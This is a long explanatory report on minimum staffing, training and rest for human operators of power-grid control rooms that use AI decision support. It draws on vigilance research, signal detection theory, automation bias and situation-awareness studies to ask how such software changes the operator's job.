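# Minimum staffing, training and rest for human operators of AI-assisted critical infrastructure

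## Control rooms, their operators and what changes when software recommends the action

Control room operators monitor and direct large technical systems, such as power grids, nuclear reactors, pipelines and air traffic, in real time from a central room. They usually work in shifts around the clock. Regulators and employers set minimums for staffing, training and rest, which largely assume that the operator works out what to do. Some software now recommends an action and leaves the operator to judge it, which raises the question of how many operators, how much practice and how much rest the changed job needs.

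### What a transmission control room does

A transmission grid carries electricity at high voltage from power stations to local networks. Supply and demand have to match at every moment, and any mismatch pushes the grid's frequency away from its target (50 hertz in Europe, 60 in North America). Over a shift, operators keep that balance, watch line loading and substation voltage, approve or postpone maintenance outages, and respond when equipment fails.

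Koster (2025), in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, observed two half-shifts in a control room of TenneT, the Dutch transmission company. Regular operators each looked after a region and spent much of their time on planned switching and maintenance. Senior operators oversaw the whole network and took the harder cases of congestion, which occurs when a line or transformer nears or exceeds its limit. Operators monitored the grid actively, forming a guess about what it was doing and then moving from screen to screen to test that guess. This gave them situation awareness, a grasp of the system's current state, what it means and what will happen next.

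Grid control rooms use several layers of software. Telemetry brings in measurements from substations every few seconds. Some readings are wrong or missing, so a state estimator calculates the set of voltages and flows that best fits the available readings. Alarms flag values outside their limits. Contingency analysis then simulates the loss of each important line, transformer or generator in turn and lists the losses that would overload other equipment.

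That last calculation is used to apply the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to survive the failure of any single element. Two parallel lines that can each carry 100 megawatts could together carry 200, but if one fails the other has to carry the whole load, so the safe total is 100. Koster found that TenneT's operators sometimes let loading reach 100 to 120% of the N-1 limit for a while. At 120 megawatts in this example, neither line is overloaded, but if one failed, the other would be 20% over its rating.

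North American rules call these people "system operators" and divide the work among three roles:

- A balancing authority matches generation to demand within its area and helps to hold the frequency.
- A transmission operator runs the lines and substations of its own network, or directs others who do.
- A reliability coordinator watches a wide area that takes in several of these organisations, and can order them to act.

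One company can hold more than one role. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the mandatory standards for all three, including the training standards for their operators.

### Three modes of AI in the control room

In a November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations, NERC distinguished three modes: decision-making support, co-pilot and active control. In practice, they differ in how much of the task they leave to the operator.

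TenneT's GridOptions tool is decision support. It displays possible plans for relieving congestion, and a person chooses one and carries it out. The closest grid example of the co-pilot mode is SEA-IT, an alarm tool from the US National Laboratory of the Rockies. *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (Kroposki, 2025) includes a sample screen on which the software groups many alarms into a few findings and shows a yes-or-no prompt for each: whether to restart a dead data link, re-run the power-flow calculation, or change generator output. It also displays a warning that an energy emergency may be coming, along with the relevant procedure.

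Swissgrid, the Swiss transmission company, uses active control. Its Optimizer software determines how much control energy (reserve power that corrects imbalances) the grid needs, selects the cheapest offers and activates them without waiting for approval. Operators check the results regularly.

According to Steiner's *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, the Optimizer began as a decision support tool that operators rarely used, partly because using it took too much time. Swissgrid brought in interns to raise the usage rate, then turned the tool into an autopilot, which went into live operation between January and May 2025. A tool can therefore move from advising operators to acting on its own partly because busy operators don't have time to use its advice. Steiner, who works in the company's communications team, gives no figures on how often operators find the Optimizer's choices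 wrong.

### Tools in service and tools on trial

*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions as the first AI-based decision support tool in a transmission control room. Its first version covers part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid with nine controllable substations, where line capacity is short and solar developers want many new connections. The tool looks for changes in grid topology that would relieve congestion. Operators can open or close switches inside substations to steer power away from a congested line, which costs little compared with paying generators to change their output.

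Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, set out the method:

1. For each time step of the coming day, the software calculates the flows under every permitted arrangement of the substations, both with the grid intact and with single elements lost.
2. It drops arrangements that overload something and favours those that stay usable for many hours.
3. It treats the rest as a map on which each point is one arrangement at one time. Moving from point to point has a cost, a weighted sum of line loading, the amount of switching and the complexity of the arrangement. The cheapest route through the day is one strategy.
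4. It repeats the search with many different weights, then selects about 20 to 30 strategies that differ from one another.
5. A full simulation, in the program that TenneT already uses for its operational studies, checks the selected strategies before operators see them.

The tool does not use a model trained on data; machine learning is mentioned only as one possible way to speed it up. In the first deployment, TenneT also did not search for new strategies each day, because the calculation was slow and operators needed to understand an unfamiliar strategy thoroughly before they would apply it. Instead, operators received a fixed shortlist, to be revised perhaps once a month, with new load-flow results every day. Simple strategies often cut the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20%.

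GridOptions shows operators several strategies side by side, with the overloads that each one leaves, and operators can choose a strategy of their own instead. The designers hoped that this would prevent both too much and too little reliance on the software, but whether it does is still unknown. In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested all eight senior operators who used GridOptions. All eight finished the 11 sub-tasks, four of them without help. The three who rated their workload put it at the bottom of the scale. But the tests included no poor recommendations, so they could not reveal automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid's wrong advice or to miss what it fails to flag.

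The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages about 90% of the state's electric load, has not gone as far. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists two current uses, forecasting how much charge the state's batteries will hold and how much power large flexible consumers will draw, from two hours to a week ahead. A third tool, for finding errors behind odd market prices, was still in development. ERCOT lists language models that would suggest actions to operators in an emergency only as a potential use. Operators still have to work out their own response to a forecast, so these tools change the job much less than GridOptions does.

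The US national laboratories are working on more ambitious designs. NLR's *eGridGPT* describes a language model that reads procedures, suggests actions and tests them on a simulated copy of the grid; the report calls this the first research effort to apply such models in a grid control room. SEA-IT grew out of that project and, according to Kroposki, should handle loads such as 1,000 alarms an hour. Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory built ChatGrid, which PNNL (2024) describes as a way to ask questions about the grid in plain language. Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* describes AI agents meant to connect separate simulation programs. None of these accounts reports a control room that relies on the tool for live operation.

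The obstacles to using AI in grid operation are partly regulatory. In *Control Room of the Future*, Choi (June 2026) described SEA-IT as running on the laboratory's own computers with federal funding, and listed the remaining obstacles: scarce training data, rare events that no model has seen, and security standards that keep utilities off cloud services. Choi also asked, "Does AI follow NERC certification?" No standard yet answers that question, though human system operators must be certified.

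Other announcements from 2026 also concern trials. VDE dialog's *Grid operations* (2026) shows GridCompanion, an assistant from the German research institute Fraunhofer, in use in a control-systems laboratory. In Britain, NESO, the national system operator, found that existing programs for optimising topology were too slow for same-day or next-day use, and that their sparse interfaces made them less effective in a control room. In April 2026, *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) still described GridOptions' help as one-way, because the software recommends actions but the operator cannot ask it to refine a plan.

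Few grid operators have spent years approving actions that software proposed, so most evidence on how this work affects people has to come from aviation, nuclear plants and laboratory experiments.

### One congestion event, handled twice

Suppose an evening forecast shows that a 110-kilovolt line will be overloaded from noon to three the next day because of strong sun and a second line being out for maintenance.

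Without a recommendation, the senior operator first looks for the cause of a possible overload. Koster watched operators compare load forecasts with the weather, the maintenance schedule and market prices, since a fall in price may lead producers to cut output, which would remove the problem. If the overload looks real, the operator thinks of a switching arrangement that might relieve it, often one that worked before, predicts where the power will go instead, and tests the idea in a simulation. If the new arrangement overloads another line or fails the N-1 check, the operator tries another or turns to redispatch, which means paying generators to change their output. The phone calls and switching follow once the operator has settled on a solution.

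Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues recorded 20 steps, seven of them decisions, for the same evening with GridOptions. The operator opens the tool, picks the day and the data, and sees the overloaded hours marked in colour. A second table shows which elements are overloaded and by how much. The operator decides that a remedy is needed, adds the proposed strategies to the screen and identifies the best one. The operator then checks its line loadings and opens a drawing that shows which switches to move. Operators sometimes skipped the drawing because they already knew which switches to move.

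None of the 20 steps requires the operator to ask why the line is overloaded, think up a remedy or predict its effect before seeing the result, though an operator can still do so. The operator now only has to recognise the problem, rank the suggested remedies and carry one out.

An overload can also arrive without warning, as in one case Koster observed. The senior operator quickly cut off a section of the grid as a "pocket", which relieved the line but left the system at greater risk for a time. The operator then searched several separate systems for the cause, comparing forecasts with live readings by hand. Forecasts ran only every one to three hours, and a tool that plans from forecasts is of little help in the first minutes of an event they missed. The operator has to diagnose the problem, devise a response and predict its effects, steps the tool takes over on an ordinary evening. Koster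 and colleagues have sketched a real-time mode in which the operator would narrow the problem and software would return options in under five minutes. This would help in a case like this one, but it would also give operators even less practice at those steps.

### Three floors and two kinds of rule

A staffing floor is the minimum number of qualified operators who must be on shift. A training floor is the minimum instruction and practice a person must have before starting work as an operator and while working as one. A rest floor is the minimum time off between shifts, though rules often set it as a maximum number of working hours instead.

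A rule can set any of these minimums in two ways. A prescriptive rule states the number or action required, such as a maximum of 16 hours' work in 24. An inspector can check compliance against a roster in minutes, and an employer knows exactly what is required. But the requirement stays the same when the work changes. A company could install a tool like GridOptions, keep giving the same hours of training and still comply, even though its operators now devise far fewer plans on an ordinary shift.

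A performance-based rule sets the result an employer must show and lets the employer choose how to achieve it. For training, it might require each crew to clear an unforecast overload in a simulator within a set time, with the recommending software switched off. This would measure unaided performance directly, and an employer whose operators were out of practice would have to find a way to restore their skills. Such a rule is harder to write and enforce, because somebody has to choose the scenarios, set the pass mark and judge the result.

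A staffing rule of either kind also has to specify the conditions it covers, because two operators may manage comfortably while the software works but be too few when it fails.

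## Vigilance and how it is measured

Someone has to notice when control room software goes wrong. With a tool like GridOptions, that could mean spotting one bad forecast or one unreported overload after weeks of sound results. Psychologists call this ability vigilance and have studied it since the 1940s, mostly with tasks much simpler than running a grid.

### Vigilance, fatigue, boredom and situation awareness

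Vigilance is the ability to keep detecting rare and unpredictable signals over a long watch. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes vigilance, which is directed at certain signals, from arousal, the body's general readiness to react. An operator who is wide awake but absorbed in a phone call about an outage can miss a voltage drifting out of range.

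Vigilance has a level, which is the share of signals a person detects over the whole watch, and a trend, which is how that share changes during the watch. The share usually falls, and researchers call this the vigilance decrement. Someone who consistently misses a third of signals throughout the watch shows no decrement but is still a poor monitor.

Fatigue is a reduced capacity to perform caused by lost sleep, a long time awake, the time of day or long hours of work. It makes vigilance worse, but even a rested person can get worse at detecting signals within half an hour. Some researchers think the feeling of boredom causes this decline.

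Situation awareness includes understanding and prediction as well as detection, so it needs its own test. *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC* (Fallon, 2026) describes one that PNNL used in simulator training with operators from four utilities. From time to time, the trainer asked what had changed, what state the system was in and what would happen next, then rated the answers from 1 to 5. An operator could notice every change and still predict poorly what would happen next. The ratings missed part of the operators' thinking, which moved quickly from what was happening to what to do about it.

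### Mackworth's clock experiments

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators looking for German submarines missed more of the blips on their screens as a watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why, and he published the first laboratory results in 1948.

In the Mackworth clock test, participants watched a pointer move around a blank dial. According to See's *Vigilance* (2014), the pointer moved 0.3 inches every second but occasionally jumped 0.6 inches. Participants had to report these double jumps. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* gives the rate as 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half-hour. At either rate, no more than one movement in a hundred was a double jump.

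*Vigilance and Target Detection*, published by National Academies Press, reports that detection accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour of a two-hour session and more slowly after that. A 1974 review of many vigilance tasks found that the decline was usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15.

Mackworth also tried several changes to the watch:

- Some participants did two half-hour sessions with a half-hour break between them. Their performance recovered fully after the break.
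- Others watched for two hours while waiting for a telephone message. Waiting made them worse overall, but their detection rose sharply when the message came after an hour and urged them to try harder.
- A third group had a second display showing an aircraft that would enter a danger zone, and expected more signals at that point. This made no difference.
- Telling participants how well they were doing reduced or removed the decline, as Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, report.

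The steep early fall followed by a plateau is a group average, and Hemmerich and colleagues point out that individual results rarely follow that curve. These results alone therefore do not justify a 30-minute limit for control room operators.

### Underload and depletion

The decline has two main explanations. The underload explanation is that a quiet display gives the watcher too little to think about, so they get bored, respond mechanically and start thinking about something else. The depletion explanation is that monitoring is hard work that uses up limited mental resources faster than they recover.

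If depletion causes the decline, harder tasks should make it steeper, and they often do. *Control Room Operators' Cue Utilization Predicts Cognitive Resource Consumption*, a 2019 study of operators during their regular work, cites experiments in which fainter signals or a second task led to slower responses and more misses, while warning signals improved performance. Detection also gets worse when events come faster, even if the proportion of signals stays the same. Gawron (2019) recounts in *The Watching* that the psychologists Warm, Dember and Hancock dismissed underload as a myth because people who do these tasks rate them as demanding and frustrating.

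Some evidence also supports the underload explanation. Hemmerich and colleagues cite studies in which people reported more off-task thoughts as a task went on, and others in which they did better when the task was more varied or was paired with a second task. It is also hard to explain by depletion alone why Mackworth's telephone message helped. The message gave participants no rest, so it should have done little for them if they had run out of mental resources.

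Experiments with complex displays have had mixed results. In one, observers who had to watch three displays at once got worse from the first signal. In others, people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed signals throughout.

Researchers have since tried to reconcile the overload and underload explanations. One theory is that mental resources stay constant but people gradually lose control over where they direct them. Another is that people keep weighing the task against other things they could be doing, and put in less effort when it seems less worthwhile. The second theory would explain the telephone result, since the message gave participants a reason to try again. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* (2025) combined a driving-based tracking task with target detection for about 12 minutes,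 and its two experiments gave some support to overload, underload and this second theory.

One study cited by Hemmerich and colleagues found that vigilance declined under low and high mental load but not under medium load, though another study did not reproduce this. If the effect is real, software that reduces operators' workload could help them during busy periods but make them worse at monitoring during quiet ones.

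### Missing a signal or hesitating to report it

A falling detection rate can mean that people have become worse at telling signals from normal events, or more reluctant to report a signal. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) argue in *Beyond detection rate* that the detection rate alone cannot separate the two. Signal detection theory separates them by also counting false alarms, the normal events that a person wrongly reports as signals.

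The theory assumes that signals and normal events both produce varying amounts of evidence in the observer's mind, along two overlapping bell curves. The observer responds when the evidence passes some threshold. H is the proportion of signals reported (hits) and F is the proportion of normal events reported (false alarms). The function z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(90%) is 1.28. Two measures follow:

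d' = z(H) - z(F)

c = -(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the two curves. The criterion, c, shows where the threshold lies. Zero is neutral, and a positive value means the observer is reluctant to respond.

Suppose an operator's results change like this over a watch:

| | Start of watch | End of watch |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 90% | 75% |
| False alarms | 5% | 2% |
| d' | 2.93 | 2.73 |
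| c | 0.18 | 0.69 |

Sensitivity (d') is 1.282 + 1.645, or 2.93, at the start and 0.674 + 2.054, or 2.73, at the end. It falls only slightly, while c rises almost fourfold. If d' had stayed at 2.93 and only c had changed, the hit rate would still have fallen to 78%. Greater reluctance to respond therefore accounts for about 12 of the 15 percentage points lost.

Reluctance can be reasonable. Gawron gives the formula for the best threshold, expressed as β, the ratio by which the evidence should favour a signal before the observer responds:

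β = (probability of no signal / probability of a signal) × (value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)

If one event in 1,000 is a real fault, and the stakes are 100 times higher when there is a fault than when there isn't, β is 999 / 100, or about 10. An operator who learns on the job that faults are rare should therefore require stronger evidence of a fault than one who has just finished a simulator course with many faults.

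New operators may show a larger decline in vigilance than experienced ones partly because training usually packs many signals into a short time, so trainees expect too many at first and then adjust. Gawron reports that fewer signals in training reduced the decline. But National Academies Press cites several studies in which people trained with frequent signals performed better afterwards. Training with frequent signals may raise overall detection and still leave a steeper decline, so a course designer would have to measure both.

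Researchers still disagree about how much of the decline is a real loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate trace the dispute back to 1963, when one pair of researchers found that observers became more reluctant to report a signal and another found that they became less sensitive. A 1995 review by See and colleagues found that sensitivity fell in the vast majority of 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies, with an average effect size of 0.71, which is moderate to large.

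Much of that loss could be an artefact of having very few false alarms. Suppose the hit rate falls from 90% to 75% and the observer never makes a false alarm. Since z(0) has no finite value, the analyst has to substitute a small false alarm rate, such as 0.5%. The calculated d' then falls from 3.86 to 3.25, even if the observer has only become more reluctant to report a signal, because the false alarm rate was already zero and could not fall with the hit rate.

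Thomson and colleagues tested this idea by asking people to spot words for four-legged animals. For one group they mixed in words for other animals, which attracted more false alarms. Sensitivity seemed to fall when they analysed all the words together, but not when they compared the targets only with these lures. Critics replied that Thomson's team had ignored large parts of the earlier research, and Klein and Feltmate agree that the result doesn't rule out sensitivity loss in general.

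Observers may also have stopped paying attention to the display for a while. When researchers reanalysed one large data set and allowed for such lapses, they found evidence of lapses rather than lost sensitivity. In a control room, a clearer display would help an operator who can't tell a fault from normal variation, but would do little for one who isn't paying attention.

### Tests of alertness and workload

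The psychomotor vigilance task measures how fast people react. A timer appears on a screen at random intervals, and the person presses a button to stop it. The test usually lasts ten minutes or less. Researchers look at the average reaction time, the slowest tenth of responses and the number of lapses, which they usually define as responses of 500 milliseconds or more. People hardly improve with practice, so the test can be repeated often, and even a three-minute version detects sleep loss. *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control* (2026) calls the task the behavioural gold standard.

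The reaction-time test is much simpler than an operator's work. The timer is easy to see and always needs the same response, while an operator may have to decide whether a slow drift in voltage matters. A good score shows that the operator is awake enough to react, but it doesn't show that the operator will spot the drift. The test also interrupts the watch, and interruptions tend to restore an operator's ability to detect problems.

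A secondary task, such as pressing a button whenever a small light comes on, lets the operator continue the main job. Slower responses would suggest that the main job leaves less spare capacity. In an early experiment that combined lights with a version of Mackworth's clock, people detected the most signals and made the fewest false reports when they were responding quickly to the lights. However, the extra task changes what it is meant to measure, because it can overload a busy operator or keep a bored one awake.

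Workload ratings are easier to collect than direct measures of vigilance. With the NASA Task Load Index, people finish a task and then rate how demanding it felt. GridOptions users put their workload at the bottom of the scale, but the rating can't show whether the tool supported them well or left them with too little to do.

The largest set of ratings from control rooms comes from *Controller Alertness over the Shift* (Terranova and Gibson, 2019), which collected 62,376 hourly sleepiness ratings from more than 750 pipeline controllers in 77 control rooms. The controllers rated themselves alert 82% of the time and sleepy 2% of the time. Yet a quarter of them said they were not always alert and vigilant at work. People are poor at noticing their own lapses and may not want to report them in a workplace assessment. The ratings also do not record what the controllers missed.

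*Control Room of the Future: Stage 5* (Goodwin, Vered and colleagues, 2026) used eye-tracking glasses to record where two operators from the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) looked during a day of training. Each operator worked with seven screens, and the scenarios used 28 applications. In one three-minute period, the two operators looked at different applications at different times. The researchers also collected workload and situation awareness ratings after each scenario.

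The researchers chose training scenarios because ordinary shifts don't always include stressful work, and they made no recordings in the live control room because its data are confidential. The study can therefore show how operators search for information in a busy period, but not whether they keep looking in a quiet one. Eye tracking can also mislead because people can look at a number without taking it in.

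PNNL plans to record which displays operators open after an event such as a generator trip and compare them with an ideal sequence. Fallon's score divides the number of correct steps by the total of correct, extra and missing steps. An operator who opens four of the five correct displays and one unnecessary display scores 4 / (4 + 1 + 1), or 67%. The score works only if there is a single best sequence, but the two Australian operators took different routes, so there may be several good ones.

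EEG records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, so it can follow changes from moment to moment without requiring the operator to do anything. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* (2020) tested brain and body measures on professional air traffic controllers in the laboratory and in realistic conditions. *Multimodal EEG and Eye-Tracking Assessment of Perceived Mental Workload and Situation Awareness* (2026) combined EEG with eye tracking in a simulated monitoring task. Such signals mostly reflect arousal or effort, and both may be high in an operator who is arguing on the phone and ignoring the screen.

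### Planting test signals in live work

The most direct way to test whether people detect rare events is to stage them. In airport baggage screening, X-ray machines can insert a stored image of a weapon into the picture of a passenger's bag and record whether the screener stops the bag. The employer then knows how many weapon images appeared, whereas the number of real threats is rarely known.

See describes a 1995 study in which Pigeau and colleagues added simulated aircraft tracks to the live air picture at NORAD, the North American air defence command. Operators used this picture to identify aircraft entering Canadian airspace, and the false tracks looked exactly like real ones. Detection did not decline over the watch as a whole, but it did decline among operators on the midnight to 7 a.m. shift.

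Undercover tests use the same principle without the software. In 2006, screeners at Newark airport failed 20 of 22 tests in which agents carried hidden bombs and guns through checkpoints. These results show that detection was poor, but not that it declined over time. Some of the weapons were also under the agents' clothes, where closer attention to an X-ray screen would not have found them.

Planted signals can make operators seem better at detection than they normally are, because people detect a larger share of signals when signals are more common. Telling operators afterwards which events were tests also improves their detection. The results therefore describe a control room that plants signals, and performance may fall if the employer stops planting them. Gawron warns that false signals can also worsen performance, because they amount to crying wolf and can give operators a wrong idea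 of the system's state. In one radar experiment, irrelevant signals made people much slower to detect the real ones.

On a grid, an operator could also respond to an overload planted as a test by switching a real line. The software would have to reveal the test before any command reached a substation, and keep the test from hiding a real alarm.

Tests with few planted events are also imprecise. If an operator detects 75% of signals on average, the result of a test with 20 planted events will typically be off by about ten percentage points by chance, which is about two-thirds of the 15-point decline in the example above. An employer would need to pool results over many shifts or operators before drawing conclusions.

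Calculating d' would be harder still, because a control room has no obvious count of normal events. A baggage screener judges one bag at a time, but a voltage reading that changes every few seconds doesn't divide easily into occasions when the operator could have raised a false alarm. Planted recommendations would be easier to count, since the operator accepts or rejects each one separately.

### Whether the decline appears in real jobs

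The psychologist Peter Hancock argues that the vigilance decrement is largely a product of the laboratory, because experimenters force people to watch something dull for no good reason and the people stop trying. Laboratory signals are also often faint and brief, like the blips on a wartime radar screen, while a control room alarm can stay visible until somebody deals with it.

Hemmerich and colleagues accept that experiments should be more realistic, but reply that detection also declines in automated driving, surveillance and military monitoring. More realistic tasks often produce a similar pattern. In 1978, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had 52 people watch a simulated radar display with 16 aircraft for two hours, and they took longer to spot changes as the session went on.

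See cites two more recent studies with professionals. In one, 42 security camera operators watched 90 minutes of video from diamond processing plants. About 23% lost concentration in the first half-hour, 60% in the second and 50% in the third. In the other, 30 ships' officers kept four-hour watches in a bridge simulator for eight days. They reacted more slowly on a separate vigilance test at the end of a watch than at the beginning, but this doesn't show that they missed more ships.

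One study of people checking mammograms for signs of cancer, however, found no loss of sensitivity over time, perhaps because they knew how serious a miss could be. The NORAD operators also sustained their performance well, except on the midnight shift. The decline seen in the laboratory is a risk at work too, but its size depends heavily on the job, so the 10% loss of detections in half an hour among Mackworth's participants may not apply to grid operators.

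Grid operators' work gives them some protection against losing vigilance. At TenneT, operators formed guesses and moved between screens to test them, and phone calls and switching interrupt the monitoring. A tool that makes recommendations removes some of that activity, most of all on quiet nights, when the time of day also makes it harder to stay alert.

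## Accepting wrong recommendations and losing track of the system

An operator can be wide awake, look straight at a recommendation and still approve a bad plan. Suppose a tool like GridOptions proposes some switching, the operator carries it out, and an hour later a line is overloaded. The log might look much the same in all of these cases:

- The plan was wrong and readings on another screen contradicted it, but the operator followed it. Researchers call this a commission error.
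- The plan was sound, but a second problem then developed that the tool did not flag. The operator saw no warning and did not look for one. This is an omission error.
- The operator saw the overload at once but had approved plans all evening without thinking them through, and needed 20 minutes to work out where the power was now flowing. This is a loss of situation awareness.

Automation bias takes two forms, commission errors and omission errors. An operator who understands the grid well can still make either, for instance by trusting the tool when distracted by a ringing phone. Operators can also lose track of the grid while following only correct recommendations.

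Operators also make bad choices unaided, so measuring automation bias requires comparing their choices with and without the software's advice. If 30% of operators pick a harmful plan when the software recommends it, and 10% pick it with the software off, the advice accounts for 20 of the 30 percentage points.

Operators may also accept a wrong recommendation because they run out of time to check it. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "last time to decide" for the latest moment at which an action can start and still take effect. If an overloaded line will disconnect itself in 20 minutes and the remedy takes 12, the operator has eight minutes to check the advice. An operator who accepts a wrong plan at the end of that time may have had no better choice.

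### Automation bias in novices and experts

In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students did a simulated flying task with gauges that were always right. Some also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students with only the gauges. Both groups could see the same gauges, so the aid had made its users worse at noticing events the gauges showed.

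Mosier's team had already found similar errors among airline pilots in a simulator. When a false message reported an engine fire, the pilots shut the engine down, although the other instruments showed it running normally.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed such studies in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. A second operator who reads the same recommendation is therefore a weaker check than one who works out the answer separately.

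The review links automation bias to complacency, which here means checking the automation too little. Complacency appears when people do several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. Experts show it too, and simple practice does not eliminate it. Operators may be at risk of missing a software error on busy shifts because other tasks compete for their attention, and on quiet shifts because vigilance tends to decline.

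Training may still help. In a 2008 experiment, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey gave 24 people a diagnostic aid in a simulated process plant and recorded how much information they looked up before accepting its advice. Most checked too little. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked more, though this did not eliminate the risk. Letting operators experience failures is a much stronger measure than warning them that the software can be wrong.

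### Measuring situation awareness

NERC's *Situational Awareness for the System Operator* (2017), a voluntary guideline, uses the three levels of situational awareness defined by the psychologist Mica Endsley: perception, comprehension and projection. It assigns these levels to an operator's duties. For a reliability coordinator, watching the frequency involves perception and comprehension, while adjusting planned outages after an unexpected failure requires all three. The guideline does not set a test or a pass mark.

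Researchers have three common ways to measure situation awareness:

- In Endsley's SAGAT method, the trainer freezes a simulation, blanks the screens and asks about the state of the system. The simulator's own record supplies the right answers. But the freeze interrupts the work, and an operator who knows exactly which screen to open can lose marks for not having memorised the number on it.
- SPAM, the Situation Present Assessment Method, leaves the screens on. The researcher asks a question during the task and times the answer. A quick correct answer suggests that the operator knew it or knew where to find it.
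- In SART, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, operators rate themselves. The score is understanding minus the difference between the demands of the situation and the attention available for it.

With U for understanding, D for demand and S for the supply of attention, the SART formula is:

SART = U - (D - S)

Suppose an operator working without decision support rates understanding at 5, demand at 6 and attention at 5 on seven-point scales. The score is 5 - (6 - 5), or 4. With decision support, the operator rates understanding at 4, demand at 3 and attention at 5, which gives 4 - (3 - 5), or 6. The score rises by half because the job feels easier, even though the operator understands less. An employer that wants to know whether its operators still understand what the grid is doing should therefore ask them questions with known answers.

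Some of the questions should be about the software. Slides by SA Technologies, Endsley's company, describe operators losing track of the automation's state as well as the system's. One example is the Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992, whose crew may have selected a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they wanted an angle of 3.3 degrees. A grid operator might similarly think a recommendation is based on the latest forecast when the tool is still using the previous one.

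### How the degree of automation affects recovery

In 1995, Endsley and Esin Kiris tested how people cope when an automated aid fails. Participants chose routes in a navigation task with an expert system, whose role ranged from giving advice to making every decision. When the system failed, people with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide on their own. Full automation reduced participants' comprehension of the situation but left their perception of it largely intact, and those who had kept more control lost less awareness.

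Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from actively processing information to passively receiving it. A grid operator in this condition might report every line's loading correctly but not know what would happen if a line failed. A test of current values alone would not detect the problem.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), by Endsley and David Kaber, divided a task into monitoring, generating options, choosing one and carrying it out. Thirty people worked with different combinations of human and computer control, and the automation sometimes failed. Automating the last step helped most while the automation worked, but people who no longer carried out the actions recovered worse when it failed.

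Less predictably, people had better situation awareness and a lower workload when the computer chose between options, though overall performance improved only slightly. When human and computer generated options together, they did worse than either alone, so more human involvement is not always better. GridOptions leaves the choice and the switching to operators, so the experiment gives some reason to hope they will recover better than users of a fully automatic system.

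Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis. They ranked each experiment's conditions by degree of automation, which rises as the software takes over later stages of a task or does more within a stage. They then compared four outcomes:

| Outcome | With a higher degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Routine performance | Clearly better |
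| Workload while the automation works | Lower, but the pattern was weaker |
| Performance when the automation fails | Worse |
| Situation awareness | Worse |

The harm was most likely once automation went from analysing information to selecting actions. ERCOT's forecasts count as analysis, the safer category, while GridOptions only just counts as selecting actions. But the 18 experiments used different tasks and scores, so the analysis cannot be used to estimate how many extra minutes a grid operator would need after a failure.

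Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that it applies to complex work, where trained people have many sources of information and more to do than watch one machine. They varied the degree of automation for professional operators in a realistic nuclear plant simulator, and reported in 2020 that the expected trade-offs did not appear.

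Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the study had not properly tested the lumberjack effect. They objected to the type of automation, how the study assessed situation awareness and the lack of a measure of routine performance. They also thought the study might have had too few participants to detect a difference, and pointed out that the operators' own ratings partly supported the effect.

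The dispute leaves the size of the effect in control rooms unknown. An employer installing a tool that selects actions could reasonably expect its operators' recovery performance to fall somewhat, but it would have to test them to learn by how much.

### Recent experiments with AI advice

The best recent evidence comes from a simulated chemical plant. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), Abbas, Amazu and colleagues had 47 participants handle faults in formaldehyde production. One group had software that detected the fault and recommended a response with specific values, and the other did not. The researchers recorded response times, accuracy, eye movements and heart rate, and measured situation awareness with SART and SPAM.

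The software improved performance and reduced workload. Its effect on situation awareness is less clear. The paper's abstract reports an increase, but its introduction warns of a possible reduction and of over-reliance. Both could be true, because a lighter workload can raise the self-rating while people understand less, as in the SART example above. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, which describes a similar system in a simulated control room, also found better performance and lower workload, but it reports a trade-off with situation awareness, which may fall as operators come to depend on the guidance.

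In an older nuclear experiment that Abbas and colleagues cite, Hsieh and colleagues (2012) trained 32 graduate students to identify the right procedure for an abnormal event. With decision support, the students made 25% fewer errors and took 25% less time. These gains are a good reason to install the software, but they reflect what happens when its advice helps, and an average over many events can hide what people do on the few occasions when the advice is wrong.

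There is less evidence from power grids. TenneT's eight senior operators gave GridOptions a trust score of 69 out of 100, which Viebahn and colleagues call moderate. The operators had little familiarity with AI tools and were neutral about relying on them. The researchers expected people with lower trust to check the software more, at least when they have time. But months of good advice can increase trust, so this caution may not last. Two of the three operators who rated their workload had been chosen for their excellent results in the earlier tasks, so less practised users might find the tool more work to use.

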